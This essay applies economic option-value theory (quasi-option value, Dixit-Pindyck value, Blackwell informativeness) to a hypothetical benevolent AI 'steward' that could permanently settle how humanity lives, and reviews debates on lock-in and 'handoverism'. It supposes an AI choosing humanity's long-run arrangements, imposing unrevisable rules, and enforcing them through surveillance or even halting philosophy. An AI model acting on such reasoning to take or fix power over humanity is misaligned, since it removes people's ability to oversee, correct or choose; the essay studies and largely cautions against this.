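# How much should a capable AI sacrifice to keep humanity's options open?

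## Stabilizing the world without settling its future

A very capable artificial intelligence (AI) might one day be able to keep the world safe by preventing wars, engineered plagues and coups. An AI with that much power could probably also decide how people and their descendants will live for ages to come, including who owns what and who has a vote. It could put what look like good arrangements in place at once, or it could keep the peace and leave the large questions open until people know more, though waiting might mean large losses. Economists have developed theory for choices like this, where acting now brings a gain but destroys the chance to act on later knowledge. Their theory gives a way to ask how large the losses from delay may become before the AI should stop waiting.

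### The steward's choice

This section calls an AI of this kind a steward, and the term also covers a group of AIs acting as one. By assumption, a steward means well, can prevent catastrophe, and can enforce lasting arrangements. Many people doubt that anyone will build one, or would recognize it if they did. Those doubts concern whether the choice will ever come up, but the choice is hard even if all the assumptions are granted.

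Stabilizing the world means keeping the risk of war, catastrophe and seizure of power low without choosing humanity's long-run arrangements. Settling its future means fixing one of those arrangements now, in a way that is difficult or impossible for people to undo. A steward that waits stabilizes the world without settling its future, which leaves the choice for later.

Suppose the danger of war has passed and ships that can reach other stars are ready to leave. The steward could lay down a permanent rule today for who owns the resources they find. Arrangement A would give every living person an equal share to use or sell, while Arrangement B would hold everything in trust so that later generations have as much say as this one. Once the ships have left under either rule, with machines aboard to enforce it, there may be no way to call them back. The steward could instead forbid all claims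 for a century and let people argue about the rule. But the resources would go unused in the meantime, and people who would have enjoyed them would die without doing so. Waiting also carries a hazard, a chance per unit of time that it ends in catastrophe or in somebody else's permanent rule.

Suppose the right arrangement is worth 100 and the wrong one 40, in whatever units the steward uses to compare futures, and the steward thinks A is right with probability 0.7. The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. Settling on A has an expected value of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 = 82, while settling on B has an expected value of 58. A steward that had to settle today would therefore pick A. Waiting would mean losing 5 units of value.

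People who doubt that there are objective moral facts can still speak of what is "right." In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) suggests that they can read "the correct view" as the preferences they would have after some ideal process of reflection. On either reading, the steward may be wrong about A today and know better later.

The figure of 82 is an expected value, and no possible future is worth exactly 82. A has a 30 percent chance of being the wrong rule, which would leave the world 60 short of what it could have had. If A were a tax law, a parliament would notice the mistake after a few years, repeal it, and recover most of the 60. A permanent rule can't be repealed, so the steward has to compare the 5 lost by waiting with what it might gain by learning whether A is wrong before settling on it. The most worth giving up to keep the choice open is the largest expected loss from waiting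 at which waiting is still no worse than settling now.

### Why a settlement could last for millions of years

History gives some reason to doubt that any arrangement is permanent. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century. If the steward's rule would decay in the same way, a later generation could correct its mistakes, and there would be little reason to sacrifice much to keep options open. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would remove most of the causes of this decay. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, and their argument doesn't depend on AI smarter than that.

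Writing records only part of what people wanted, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma raised by a new technology. A stored mind could answer such questions. It might be an emulation of a human brain, or an AI that had spent a long time learning what the founders of an institution meant. Under the rule for space, such a mind could judge what counts as an equal share of a resource nobody had imagined when the ships left. Copying protects it from damage. If a computer stores the same data many times and goes by the majority, the chance that random errors change the majority falls exponentially with the number of copies. Computation is nearly as easy to protect, since error correction increases a calculation of *w* steps to a number of steps proportional to *w* log *w*. With copies spread across the Earth, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could destroy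 them all.

A perfect record of a goal is no use unless somebody acts on it. Human officials also want other things, such as status and survival, and when they die, successors with different views take over. AI staff might have none of these weaknesses if developers solve the alignment problem, which means getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman don't claim that anyone has solved it, but they think a lasting institution needs to solve only an easier version. The AI need only be human-level, its values need only be close to the founders' own, and an institution that dominates the world can use slow and wasteful safety methods because it can ban less trustworthy AI.

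AI systems might still change their values as they learn. To guard against this, the institution could restart an untouched copy of the original judge for each hard case, brief several copies with the evidence in different orders, and have them vote. Less informed copies could supervise the more informed ones. If some argument reliably turned the judges against the founding values, the institution could keep them from ever hearing it or, in the extreme case, stop philosophy altogether. For the steward, this is the most worrying part of the argument, because it means that a settlement can last with the wrong values, even ones that would not survive reflection, as long as nobody reflects on them.

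The last step of the argument concerns outside threats and assumes an institution with uncontested military and economic power. Asteroids and supervolcanoes endanger humanity mainly by blocking sunlight for some years, and nuclear-powered machines could keep running through that. To guard against rebels, the institution could in principle assign one loyal AI to watch each person. Finnveden and his co-authors suspect that much less surveillance would be enough, as long as the institution stopped others from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival power or escaping into space. They make an exception for alien civilizations, which might be stronger than the institution.

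They call the arguments about memory and outside threats solid. They are somewhat less certain of those about AI values because, although they know of no credible objection to total stability, they cannot rule out every source of drift. They are most confident that a society could be stable for millions of years on Earth, since even a completely stagnant one would last that long. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and they consider a probability of at least 20 percent fairly robust.

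These arguments concern what is feasible, and there is no working example to check them against. The authors say little about how likely such permanence is, and they allow that almost nobody might want an institution that its own founders could not later change. But feasibility is what matters for the steward, which by assumption has the power and only has to decide. Even a one-in-five chance that a wrong rule would last for a trillion years would be an enormous risk to take to avoid a modest sacrifice.

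Such a result is usually called lock-in, though definitions vary. Here it means a state of affairs that lasts very long because those who would change it cannot, which is close to the definition in Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman prefer to define lock-in as a large drop in uncertainty, when the range of long-run outcomes that still have a real chance becomes much smaller. They have good reason, because it's often unclear who counts as able to change something. For example, it's unclear whether an AI is able to make a change that its makers designed it to dislike. They also concede that their definition doesn't distinguish a society that rashly froze its best guess from a thoughtful one that remains open to changing its mind but probably won't. The steward needs to tell these apart. If people argue about arrangement A for five hundred years, remain free to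 drop it, and keep it because they still like it, they aren't locked in.

A steward that waits could use the same methods that would make a settlement last. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe an institution that is stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection, which is more or less what waiting requires. They add that some stability may be necessary to prevent anyone from ever locking in bad values. But much of the effort that stability takes, such as enforcing treaties centrally and vetting important AI systems, doesn't grow with how long the stability is meant to last. Once a society has made that effort, making things last a thousand times longer might take little more. So a steward that has stabilized the world can settle its future at almost any moment with little extra effort, and it may not notice doing so. A group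 might grow more confident in its values over hundreds of years, with no sharp point at which the lock-in occurs.

### Viatopia

In *Viatopia* (2026), an essay from Forethought, the research group where he works, MacAskill uses the word "viatopia" for an intermediate stage from which society is heading for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. *Better Futures* defines a near-best future as one with at least 90 percent of the value of a best feasible future, which is roughly what humanity would achieve if things went exceptionally well. MacAskill's idea is that we can often recognize a good intermediate stage without knowing the final destination, just as lost hikers can know that higher ground will give them a view without knowing the way home.

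MacAskill contrasts this with two older attitudes. Utopians work out the ideal society and aim for it. Their record is poor, since each generation's utopia has tended to look dreadful to later ones. Others fix the most urgent problems one at a time with no picture of the whole, which Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering and Kevin Kelly calls protopianism. MacAskill has more sympathy for this second attitude, but thinks it gives no guidance when many huge problems arrive together, and that it may lead people to take short-term gains that make the long run worse. A steward that settles on A today because it calculates that A has the higher expected value is acting a little like a utopian.

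MacAskill's provisional list of what a viatopia would contain includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, very low catastrophic risk and the ability to avoid war, all of which would help a society whatever its aims. It also includes conditions that help a society choose its direction, such as keeping a wide variety of futures possible and arranging debate so that better arguments win over time. One proposed viatopia is the "long reflection", a safe period in which humanity works out what it values.

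Most of this goes beyond stabilizing. A steward could contain every risk, but its waiting would achieve nothing if the population never reflected on anything. The last item on the list is enough stability to ensure that nobody can easily overturn these structures, so even a steward that waits has to settle the rules under which people will later choose.

The essay also leaves open how much of one good thing a society should give up for another. Abundance and optionality are both on its list, but they conflict in the case of space, because barring claims for a century means going without the wealth from space for that long. MacAskill's own estimates give some idea of the stakes. He thinks humanity's chance of surviving this century is above 80 percent, but that a surviving future will probably have less than 10 percent of the value it could have had. If we take the figures as exactly 80 and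 10 percent, making survival certain would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 percent of the value of the best feasible future. Making the surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent. These are one philosopher's judgements, and he offers the calculation as an illustration. If they are roughly right, though, a wrong arrangement worth 40 out of 100 is a mild case, and settling badly could lose far more than 60.

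MacAskill concludes that people should act as though they had almost no idea what the best futures look like, and that committing to a particular vision today would be a great mistake. His measures for keeping options open are preventing autocracy after AGI arrives, governing space, making commitments explicitly temporary, and slowing the intelligence explosion, the burst of progress that may follow once AI improves AI. A temporary rule might, for example, divide up the nearest asteroids for fifty years and then lapse.

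### Rule by a benevolent AI

Some people close to the technology care less about whether humans make the choice at all. After three weeks in San Francisco, Teslo (2026) reports in *Handing over humanity* that many people there regard yielding control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes, a position called handoverism. An employee of a large AI company told her that this was not his preferred future, but that it was much better than the one he feared most, in which everyone dies. Her main example is the essayist Scott Alexander. She reads him as favouring a version in which people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned, and then "let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity".

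Teslo thinks this promised utopia is closer to a dystopia. She doesn't see how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent, what democracy would mean under its rule, or when most of humanity would have consented. She also complains that concrete accounts of a handover are hard to find.

It is uncertain how common this view is. Parekh's newsletter essay *AI* (2026) reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community outside the AI companies holds some version of it, with a higher share among core staff inside them. The estimate is an impression from conversations, and it probably counts people who are resigned to the idea along with people who approve of it. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive who opposes the idea, said in a lecture that people in the industry share an intuition that the outcome is inevitable but do not agree that it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI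 Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026).

Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports the argument for a handover: once AI had proved better than people at curing diseases and averting disasters, people would have no good reason to keep control and might even do wrong by keeping it. Its proponents make a comparison with self-driving cars, saying that people should drive less if statistics show that the cars are safer. This reasoning is persuasive for cars because they make millions of trips, everyone agrees on what a crash is, and a city that regrets its choice can go back to human drivers. It is less persuasive for a permanent division of the resources of space, which happens only once and cannot be undone, and where people disagree about what would count as success.

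Handing over power is different from settling the future. An AI told to arrange the world as it sees fit still has to decide whether to settle the arrangements now, and it might well conclude that it should wait. One of the five versions of handover that Parekh lists from Alexander's essay is called "Night Watchman", a traditional term for a state that only keeps order. But a steward that only stabilizes the world still holds more power than any government ever has, so Teslo's questions about consent apply even before it has settled anything.

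In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that there is a middle way. He agrees that a handover is not a good solution, but he thinks every alternative he has seen, except not building superintelligent AI, either involves something worse or would collapse. If he is right, waiting is hard to sustain, and its true cost is well above 5.

### Two meanings of "sacrifice"

How much a steward should sacrifice can mean two things: how much of the gain forecast today it should give up, or how much overall value. Suppose it waits, losing 5, and still chooses A. If A is right, it gets 95 instead of the 100 it would have got by settling at once. If the steward expects to pick A whatever happens, waiting also lowers its expected result on today's forecast from 82 to 77. But waiting lets it choose B if it discovers that B is right, gaining 60 that an early settlement would have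 lost. When these gains are large enough, waiting has the higher expected value, and the steward gives up a gain forecast today without giving up any value overall.

A steward might also wait when it expects waiting to do more harm than good, even after counting everything it could learn. This is a sacrifice in the full sense, and some people seem to want it. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes a post by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, saying that society should "never sacrifice" self-determination or legitimacy for greater efficiency or security. Mills quotes an earlier remark of his that in "many cases" people will want to remain in charge, even if they decide less well than an AI would. The value of learning more cannot justify that, since Amodei already concedes that the humans will decide worse.

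One could count self-determination as part of an outcome's value. If an arrangement that people choose for themselves is worth 10 units more than the same arrangement imposed on them, and waiting would let them choose, then keeping the choice open justifies a sacrifice 10 units larger. That seems reasonable for someone who values self-determination a great deal, but it doesn't capture "never", which rules out any trade-off. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill says he does not discuss whether a great future requires a just or legitimate process as well as a good outcome.

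Neither *AGI and Lock-in* nor *Viatopia* contains a model of the steward's decision. One can be assembled from models economists built for related decisions, such as whether to develop wild land now or wait to learn more about its value. Economists use the term quasi-option value for the gain from being able to use new information, given that the irreversible act has been postponed.

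## Calculating the price of an all-or-nothing commitment

The model behind this idea began with Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972), who asked in *The Economics of Environmental Preservation* whether to preserve Hells Canyon, a gorge in the north-western United States, or dam it for hydroelectric power. A dam would earn money as soon as it ran, but the flooded canyon could not be restored, and nobody in 1972 could know how much people would value a wild canyon fifty years later. Arrow and Fisher (1974) built a general model of this kind of choice in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry published a similar one the same year. Hanemann (1989) later combined these models in one framework in *Information and the concept of option value*.

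### The dam and the valley

In the model, a planner can dam a valley in the first period or leave it alone. Building the dam destroys the valley permanently, while leaving it alone lets the planner make the same choice in the second period. The planner knows what the dam and the valley are worth in the first period, but not what they will be worth in the second. The planner cannot build a small dam, and learns equally fast with or without a dam. Both simplifications often fail in real cases.

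Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, derive the result by comparing three totals. Write B₁ for the benefits in the first period, B₂ for the benefits in the second, E for an expected value, and max for the larger of two numbers:

- Building now gives B₁(dam) + E[B₂(dam)].
- Waiting and learning nothing gives B₁(valley) + max{E[B₂(valley)], E[B₂(dam)]}.
- Waiting and learning gives B₁(valley) + E[max{B₂(valley), B₂(dam)}].

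The two totals for waiting contain the same parts in a different order. A planner who learns nothing must average over everything that might happen and then pick one option for all of it, while a planner who learns can pick the better option in each case.

Suppose that in the second period the dam will be worth 6, while the valley will be worth either 10 or 0, with equal probability. The valley is worth 5 on average, so a planner who learns nothing more builds the dam and gets 6. A planner who first learns the valley's value keeps the valley if it is worth 10 and builds the dam if it is worth 0, which gives 8 on average. The difference of 2 is the quasi-option value. It can't be negative, because a planner can always ignore new information. The general result is known as Jensen's inequality. The planner should build now only if the dam's first-period value exceeds the valley's by more than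 2.

Fisher and Hanemann try the method on a partly invented case. Botanists had found a wild relative of corn that grows back every year in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, and breeding that trait into ordinary corn might be very valuable. Clearing the land before anyone found the plant would have destroyed that chance. They suppose that preserving the land has a one-in-four chance of bringing any benefit. They put the expected future benefits at $0.763 billion for preservation and $3.111 billion for development, so development looks about four times as good on expected benefits alone. The option value is still $0.328 billion, and a planner shouldn't clear the land unless the immediate gain is larger than that. They admit to "cheating", since they already knew that the plant existed.

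None of this depends on a dislike of risk. The planner maximizes expected benefits, as Fisher (1997) points out in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. An older economic concept called option value, which comes from people's willingness to pay to keep something available, does depend on their attitude to risk.

### The steward's price

The steward is choosing between two permanent arrangements, but the calculation works the same way as for the single dam. It needs one more number, the value of never choosing either arrangement. Suppose the steward could keep renewing the ban on claims in space forever, and that this would be worth 60, which is less than the right rule is worth but more than the wrong one.

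Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, distinguishes decision makers by how much they take into account. The most naive treats the choice as now or never. A more careful one realizes that it can act later but doesn't expect to know more by then. The most sophisticated also expects to learn, and counts on using what it learns. If waiting costs 5 and reveals for certain which arrangement is right, they would calculate these values:

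| How the steward sees its choice | Settle on A now | Don't settle now |
|---|---|---|
| Now or never | 82 | 60 |
| It can settle later but will learn nothing | 82 | 77 |
| It can settle later and will learn which is right | 82 | 95 |

The value of settling now is the same in every row because a steward that has settled on A can't change course, even if it later learns that B was right. Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, describe the same asymmetry in the dam model, where a planner who learns more can reverse a decision to preserve but not a decision to build.

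Traeger then compares three differences. The net present value is the gain from acting now rather than never, which is 82 − 60 = 22. The simple option value is the gain from being able to act later rather than never, with no new information, which is 77 − 60 = 17. The quasi-option value is the gain from learning, given that the steward has postponed, which is 95 − 77 = 18. Traeger proves that acting now is strictly better only if the net present value exceeds the sum of the other two. Here 22 is less than 17 + 18 = 35, so the steward should wait and gains 13 by doing so.

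The decomposition gives the same answer as comparing 95 with 82 directly, because both sides of the comparison subtract the same 60, which cancels out. If never settling were worth 50 or 70 instead, the net present value and the simple option value would both change by 10, and waiting would still be better by 13. The decomposition is useful because it shows where a plausible calculation goes wrong. A net present value of 22 seems to strongly favor settling, but it comes from comparing A with a permanent ban that nobody is proposing. A steward that counts quasi-option value but omits simple option value makes a subtler mistake, since it compares 22 with 18 and also settles.

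Subtracting the simple option value from the net present value makes the rule more intuitive. The result, 22 − 17 = 5, is the loss from delay for someone who learns nothing. The steward should wait when the value of learning is larger than this loss. The value of learning is 18, so that is the most the steward should give up by waiting. If the loss from delay were exactly 18, both choices would be worth 82.

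A quicker way to get the same number is to multiply the chance that settling on A is a mistake by the value lost if it is, which gives 0.3 × 60 = 18. If the steward were 90 percent sure of A, the price would be 6, and at 95 percent it would be 3. If the steward were still 70 percent sure but the wrong arrangement were worth only 10, the price would be 27.

The result therefore depends almost entirely on the numbers used. A steward that is 95 percent sure of A when the evidence supports only 70 percent would refuse to give up 5 for the chance to learn, and would lose 13 in expectation as a result. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, describes a similar result from a study of Costa Rica's forests by Bulte and colleagues. They found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but that quasi-option value mattered considerably less than ordinary problems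 of valuation, such as how much the forest is worth to people elsewhere in the world. According to the chapter, there are too few other studies to say whether this is typical.

Even when waiting is right, it will usually look like a mistake afterwards. There is a 70 percent chance that A was the right arrangement, in which case waiting loses 5. In the other 30 percent of cases, the steward gets 95 instead of 40, a gain of 55. The average gain is 0.3 × 55 − 0.7 × 5 = 13, as before, but anyone who judges the steward by results will probably conclude that it wasted 5.

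The cost of waiting can be a discount on later gains instead of a fixed amount. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and later pays either 4 or 0, with equal probability. Acting now is worth 1 on average. A decision maker who waits goes ahead only in the good case, gaining 3 half of the time, or 1.5 on average. If a gain one period later is worth a fraction β of the same gain today, waiting is worth 1.5β, which is better than acting now if β is more than two-thirds. A discount of one-third would be extreme for a one-year wait, but a rate of about 0.4 percent a year is enough to produce it over a century.

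### Two option values with similar names

Other economists came to the problem from business investment. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) observed that most investment is largely irreversible, and that firms can often delay it until they know more about prices and costs. *Investment under Uncertainty*, his 1994 book with Avinash Dixit, popularized its own definition of option value. The Dixit-Pindyck option value is the value of the best plan when the decision maker can wait and learn, minus the value of the best choice when it must decide now or never. For the steward, that is 95 − 82 = 13.

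The quasi-option value of 18 is the steward's gain from learning before subtracting the loss from delay. The Dixit-Pindyck value of 13 is what remains after subtracting it. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) compares the two using an example from Dixit and Pindyck's book. A factory costs 1,600 to build and makes one widget per period. A widget sells for 200 now, and next period the price will move to either 100 or 300 and stay there. With interest at 10 percent per period, building at once is worth 600, and committing today to build next period is worth 545. Waiting to see the price, and building only if it rises, is worth 773. The Dixit-Pindyck value is the gain over building at once, which is 173. The quasi-option value is the gain over committing to build next period, which is about 227. The gap between them is the 55 that a firm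 loses by delaying if it learns nothing.

Specialists have confused the two as well. In the 1997 paper, Fisher argued that they were equivalent and hoped this would let environmental economists borrow results from finance. Mensink and Requate (2005), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, found the flaw in the proof. They split the Dixit-Pindyck value into the quasi-option value and a "pure postponement value", the gain or loss from acting later without learning anything. For the steward, these are 18 and −5, so the Dixit-Pindyck value is 13. Aslaksen and Synnestvedt replied that the two option values do coincide in some cases, such as when a decision maker who expected to learn nothing would never act. That doesn't apply to the steward, which would choose A today if it expected to learn nothing.

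The terminology remains a trap. The OECD chapter defines quasi-option value as the expected value of waiting minus the value of the better immediate commitment, which is 95 − 82. So a steward that looked up "quasi-option value" in the OECD's manual would get 13, and one that looked it up in Traeger's paper would get 18. To see why this matters, let the cost of waiting vary:

| Cost of waiting | Wait and learn | Quasi-option value | Simple option value | Dixit-Pindyck value | Better choice |
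|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 18 | 17 | 13 | Wait |
| 10 | 90 | 18 | 12 | 8 | Wait |
| 20 | 80 | 18 | 2 | 0 | Settle (82) |

Either option value gives the right answer when the steward uses it with its own rule. With the Dixit-Pindyck value, the rule is to wait whenever the value is above zero. If the steward instead treats that value as the price, the most it should pay to keep the choice open, it subtracts the cost of waiting twice. When waiting costs 10, the value is only 8, so the steward settles and loses 8 in expectation. The opposite mistake is to compute the quasi-option value and wait whenever that is above zero. When waiting costs 20, the quasi-option value is still 18, so the steward waits and gets 80 instead of 82. In this example it would wait at any cost below 40.

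Fisher and Hanemann (1985) identified a published error of this type in *Quasi-Option Value*. The economist A. Myrick Freeman had argued that quasi-option value could be negative. Fisher and Hanemann showed that Freeman had confused it with the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative if the dam's benefits are large enough.

The 2015 finance paper finds that quasi-option value has only limited use in applied work compared with Dixit and Pindyck's concept. Traeger thinks Dixit and Pindyck's concept is the simpler guide to action, but that quasi-option value better shows what one gives up and gets. Quasi-option value seems more convenient here for setting a price in advance, because it stays at 18 as the cost of waiting changes.

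### Learning that may be wrong

The calculation so far assumes that waiting reveals the right arrangement for certain, but a century of argument probably wouldn't provide that certainty. Suppose instead that the argument ends in a verdict for A or B, and that the verdict has an 80 percent chance of being correct whichever arrangement is right.

The verdict will favour A with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, in which case the steward can be about 90 percent sure of A and should settle on it. The verdict will favour B with probability 0.38. Because the steward started out leaning towards A, a verdict for B makes it only 63 percent sure of B, but that is enough to switch. The steward therefore follows the verdict either way and is right 80 percent of the time. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 = 88 before subtracting any loss from the delay, and the price falls from 18 to 6.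 If the delay reduces the value by 5, waiting is still slightly better, at 83 against 82.

Now suppose the verdict is right only 70 percent of the time. If it favours A, the steward becomes about 84 percent sure of A and settles on A. If it favours B, the two arrangements become equally likely, so the steward has no reason to prefer B. The steward may as well settle on A whatever the verdict, as it would have without one, so the price of the commitment is zero.

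That verdict can still move the steward's confidence in A from 70 percent up to 84 or down to 50, which matters to someone who wants the truth for its own sake. But it can't improve the choice. *A Calculus of Discernment* (2026) illustrates the same point with a planner who must choose between a message about a product's safety and one about its effectiveness. Without knowing the state of the world, the planner does best with the safety message, which gets 8.8 on average. Knowing the state first raises the average to 10.8, and the whole gain of 2 comes from the state in which the planner switches to the effectiveness message. If safety had been the better message in both states, knowing the state would have added nothing.

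In the running example, improving the verdict's accuracy from a coin flip to 70 percent is worth nothing, and each percentage point above 70 adds 0.6 to the price. If waiting means giving up 5, the verdict has to be right more than about 78 percent of the time to justify it. Defending delay therefore requires showing that people will learn enough to overturn the steward's present view if it is wrong, not just that they will learn something. The OECD chapter puts the point more bluntly, saying that there is nothing to gain by delay if ignorance cannot be resolved.

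### Whether expected-value maximizers neglect option value

Li (2026) argues in *Metis AI* that AI systems are bad at decisions like the steward's because most AI design rests on maximizing expected value. According to Li, this approach systematically gives too little weight to quasi-option value "because it treats the decision as a one-shot calculation". An optimizer would therefore commit too early. If that were true of all expected-value maximizers, anyone who wanted a steward to keep options open would have to build one that did not maximize expected value.

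Li is right about one-shot calculations. A steward that compares settling on A now, at 82, with a fixed plan to settle on A later, at 77, will settle now. People make this mistake too. Fisher writes in the 1997 paper that generations of cost-benefit analysts have replaced uncertain future benefits with their averages, and admits to doing the same.

The fault has little to do with maximizing, though, and comes from the list of plans, which leaves out waiting and then settling on whichever arrangement proves right. Once that plan is on the list, valued at 95, a steward that maximizes expected value will choose it. Li also writes that the threshold for an irreversible act should reflect what the act forfeits rather than its expected outcome. But settling on A forfeits the chance to learn and switch, and the value of that chance, 18, is itself an expected value.

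*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with robot planners in which an agent has to reach a goal behind two doors, one of which is locked at random. The goal is 10 steps away through either door, and trying the locked one first adds 8 steps, so guessing takes 14 steps on average. A switch shows which door is locked, and a detour to look at it adds 2 steps, for a total of 12. Many planners that rely on a learned model of the world miss this benefit because they score one fixed sequence of moves at a time. A fixed sequence can't depend on what the switch shows, so they count the detour as 2 wasted steps.

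Chowdhury and colleagues let the plan branch according to what the agent would observe. With a perfect simulator of the task, branching raised the share of successful runs from 59.0 to 87.0 percent. It added only 1 to 4 percentage points on four tasks in which the danger, such as thin ice, comes without warning, so no observation could change the best plan. Both results match the theory's predictions. The branching planner still minimized an expected value, the expected time to the goal.

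The planners that score fixed sequences replan every few moves, so they could use the information if they happened to come across it, but they don't count on it beforehand. A steward could fail in the same way. It might be entirely willing to change its mind but leave future changes of mind out of today's calculation. It would then value waiting at 77 and settle, after which its willingness to change would be no use.

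Looking one step ahead may not be enough either. Suppose the steward can hold two rounds of debate, each ending in an independent verdict that is right 70 percent of the time. One verdict alone is worthless, so a steward that considers only the next round would never hold the first. But if both verdicts favour B, then B is 70 percent likely to be right and the steward should switch. This possibility raises the expected value from 82 to about 87 before costs. A steward that plans further ahead would therefore hold the first round, and the second only if the first favoured B, as long as each round costs less than about 3.5.

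The opposite danger is counting the option value twice. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) treat quasi-option value as a correction for analysts who ignore future learning, similar to a tax on development. A steward that ignores learning and values waiting at 77 should subtract 18 from the value of settling, which lowers it from 82 to 64, and it will then correctly wait. But they agree with Freeman that quasi-option value is not a separate benefit in a properly structured analysis. The OECD chapter likewise describes it as a reminder to decide rationally. If a steward has already calculated that waiting and learning is worth 100 minus the cost, and then adds 18 because options are valuable, it will wait at any cost up to 36. At a cost of 30, it would end up with 70 when it could have had 82 by settling.

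A correct calculation can also favour acting at once. Arrow and Fisher claimed only that irreversibility reduces an act's benefits, which one then weighs against its costs as usual, so an irreversible act can still be justified. For the steward, waiting in order to learn is no sacrifice in expectation as long as it costs no more than 18, and the steward needs no special preference for open options to choose it. At a cost of 25, waiting is worth 75, and a steward that waited anyway would sacrifice 7 in expectation.

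## Adjusting for partial commitment and different ways of learning

If a planner must either dam the whole valley or leave all of it alone, expecting more information is never a reason to build sooner. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) proves this and calls the result trivial. But if the planner can build a small dam, or the steward can divide a tenth of the asteroids under arrangement A and hold back the rest, the prospect of learning more can be a reason to commit more now.

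### When commitment comes in degrees

Allowing partial commitment doesn't change the answer if value is proportional to the share committed. Suppose again that waiting reduces value by 5 and reveals the right arrangement for certain. Each percent of the resources committed to A today is worth 0.82, and each percent held back is worth 0.95. Committing half gives 88.5 and committing nothing gives 95, so the steward should still commit nothing. The answer can change if the first tenth committed is worth more than the last, or if using resources today affects how well off people are later as well as what they can still choose.

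To generalize about such cases, Epstein ranks sources of information using a criterion from the statistician David Blackwell. Source Y is more informative than source Y′ if every decision maker would do at least as well consulting Y as consulting Y′, whatever their aims and options. A verdict that is right 80 percent of the time is more informative than one that is right 70 percent of the time, because randomly reversing the first verdict one time in six makes it as accurate as the second. Many pairs of sources can't be ranked this way. One debate might always give the correct verdict when A is right but only half the time when B is right, while another has the opposite weakness. Which debate is more useful then depends on the decision.

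Blackwell's definition has an equivalent form that makes the mathematics easier. Y is more informative than Y′ if and only if every convex function of the resulting beliefs has at least as high an average under Y. (A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points.) Beliefs average to the starting belief under either source, but a better source spreads them further apart. In the earlier example, the steward ended up 90 or 37 percent sure of A after the 80 percent verdict, but 84 or 50 percent sure after the 70 percent one.

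Now let *x* be the size of the first-period choice, such as the amount of land to preserve, and let ξ stand for the beliefs people will hold once the news has arrived. Let J(*x*, ξ) be the best expected result they can still get with those beliefs, and J*ₓ* the change in J for a small increase in *x*. At the best choice of *x*, the average of J*ₓ* over all the possible news is zero, since otherwise a little more or a little less would be better. Epstein's condition follows from asking what better information does to that average:

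- If J*ₓ* is convex in ξ, better information raises the best *x* or leaves it unchanged.
- If J*ₓ* is concave in ξ, better information lowers the best *x* or leaves it unchanged.
- If J*ₓ* is neither, the answer depends on the particular sources of information.

Whether to do more today depends on how the value of doing slightly more varies with what people will later believe. If that value rises steeply when the news is extreme in one direction and falls only a little when it is extreme in the other, the prospect of more extreme news makes doing more today worthwhile.

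Epstein applies this to a planner with one unit of farmland, who can pave any part of it now and more later but can never turn a highway back into a farm. Here *x* is the land left unpaved. An extra acre of farmland adds no value later if the news makes the planner want to pave it anyway. If the news makes the planner wish for more farmland than there is, the acre adds the difference in value between a farm and a highway. So J*ₓ* is the larger of zero and an expected value. Because an expected value is linear in beliefs, J*ₓ* is convex in them, and the prospect of better information is a reason to pave less now. The planner gains nothing from distinguishing two pieces of news if both would make it regret the paving. This fits the earlier finding that a verdict too weak to change the steward's choice adds nothing to how much the steward should sacrifice to keep options open.

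The result doesn't extend to every irreversible choice. Epstein also looks at a person who decides how much to spend now and how much to save. If the person expects better information about the future, they may spend more or less now, even though money spent is gone for good.

### Why learning can favor using more now

In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) worked out what determines whether expecting to learn more about a risk should make a society more or less careful now. They studied a good that may turn out to be toxic, with harm that depends on how much has built up over time, as with carbon dioxide and asbestos. They wanted to know whether economics supports the Precautionary Principle, which appears in the Rio Declaration and says that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious and irreversible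 damage. They compared two societies that face the same risk, only one of which expects to learn more about it. If the principle is sound, that society should take at least as much care now as the other.

In their model a society consumes *c*₁ of a free good now and *c*₂ later. A fraction δ of what it consumes now stays in the environment, and each unit of the accumulated total causes an unknown damage *x*. News *y* about the damage arrives before the society chooses *c*₂. It therefore chooses *c*₁ to maximize

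*u*(*c*₁) + E*ᵧ* [ max over *c*₂ of E( *v*(*c*₂ − *x*(δ*c*₁ + *c*₂)) given *y* ) ].

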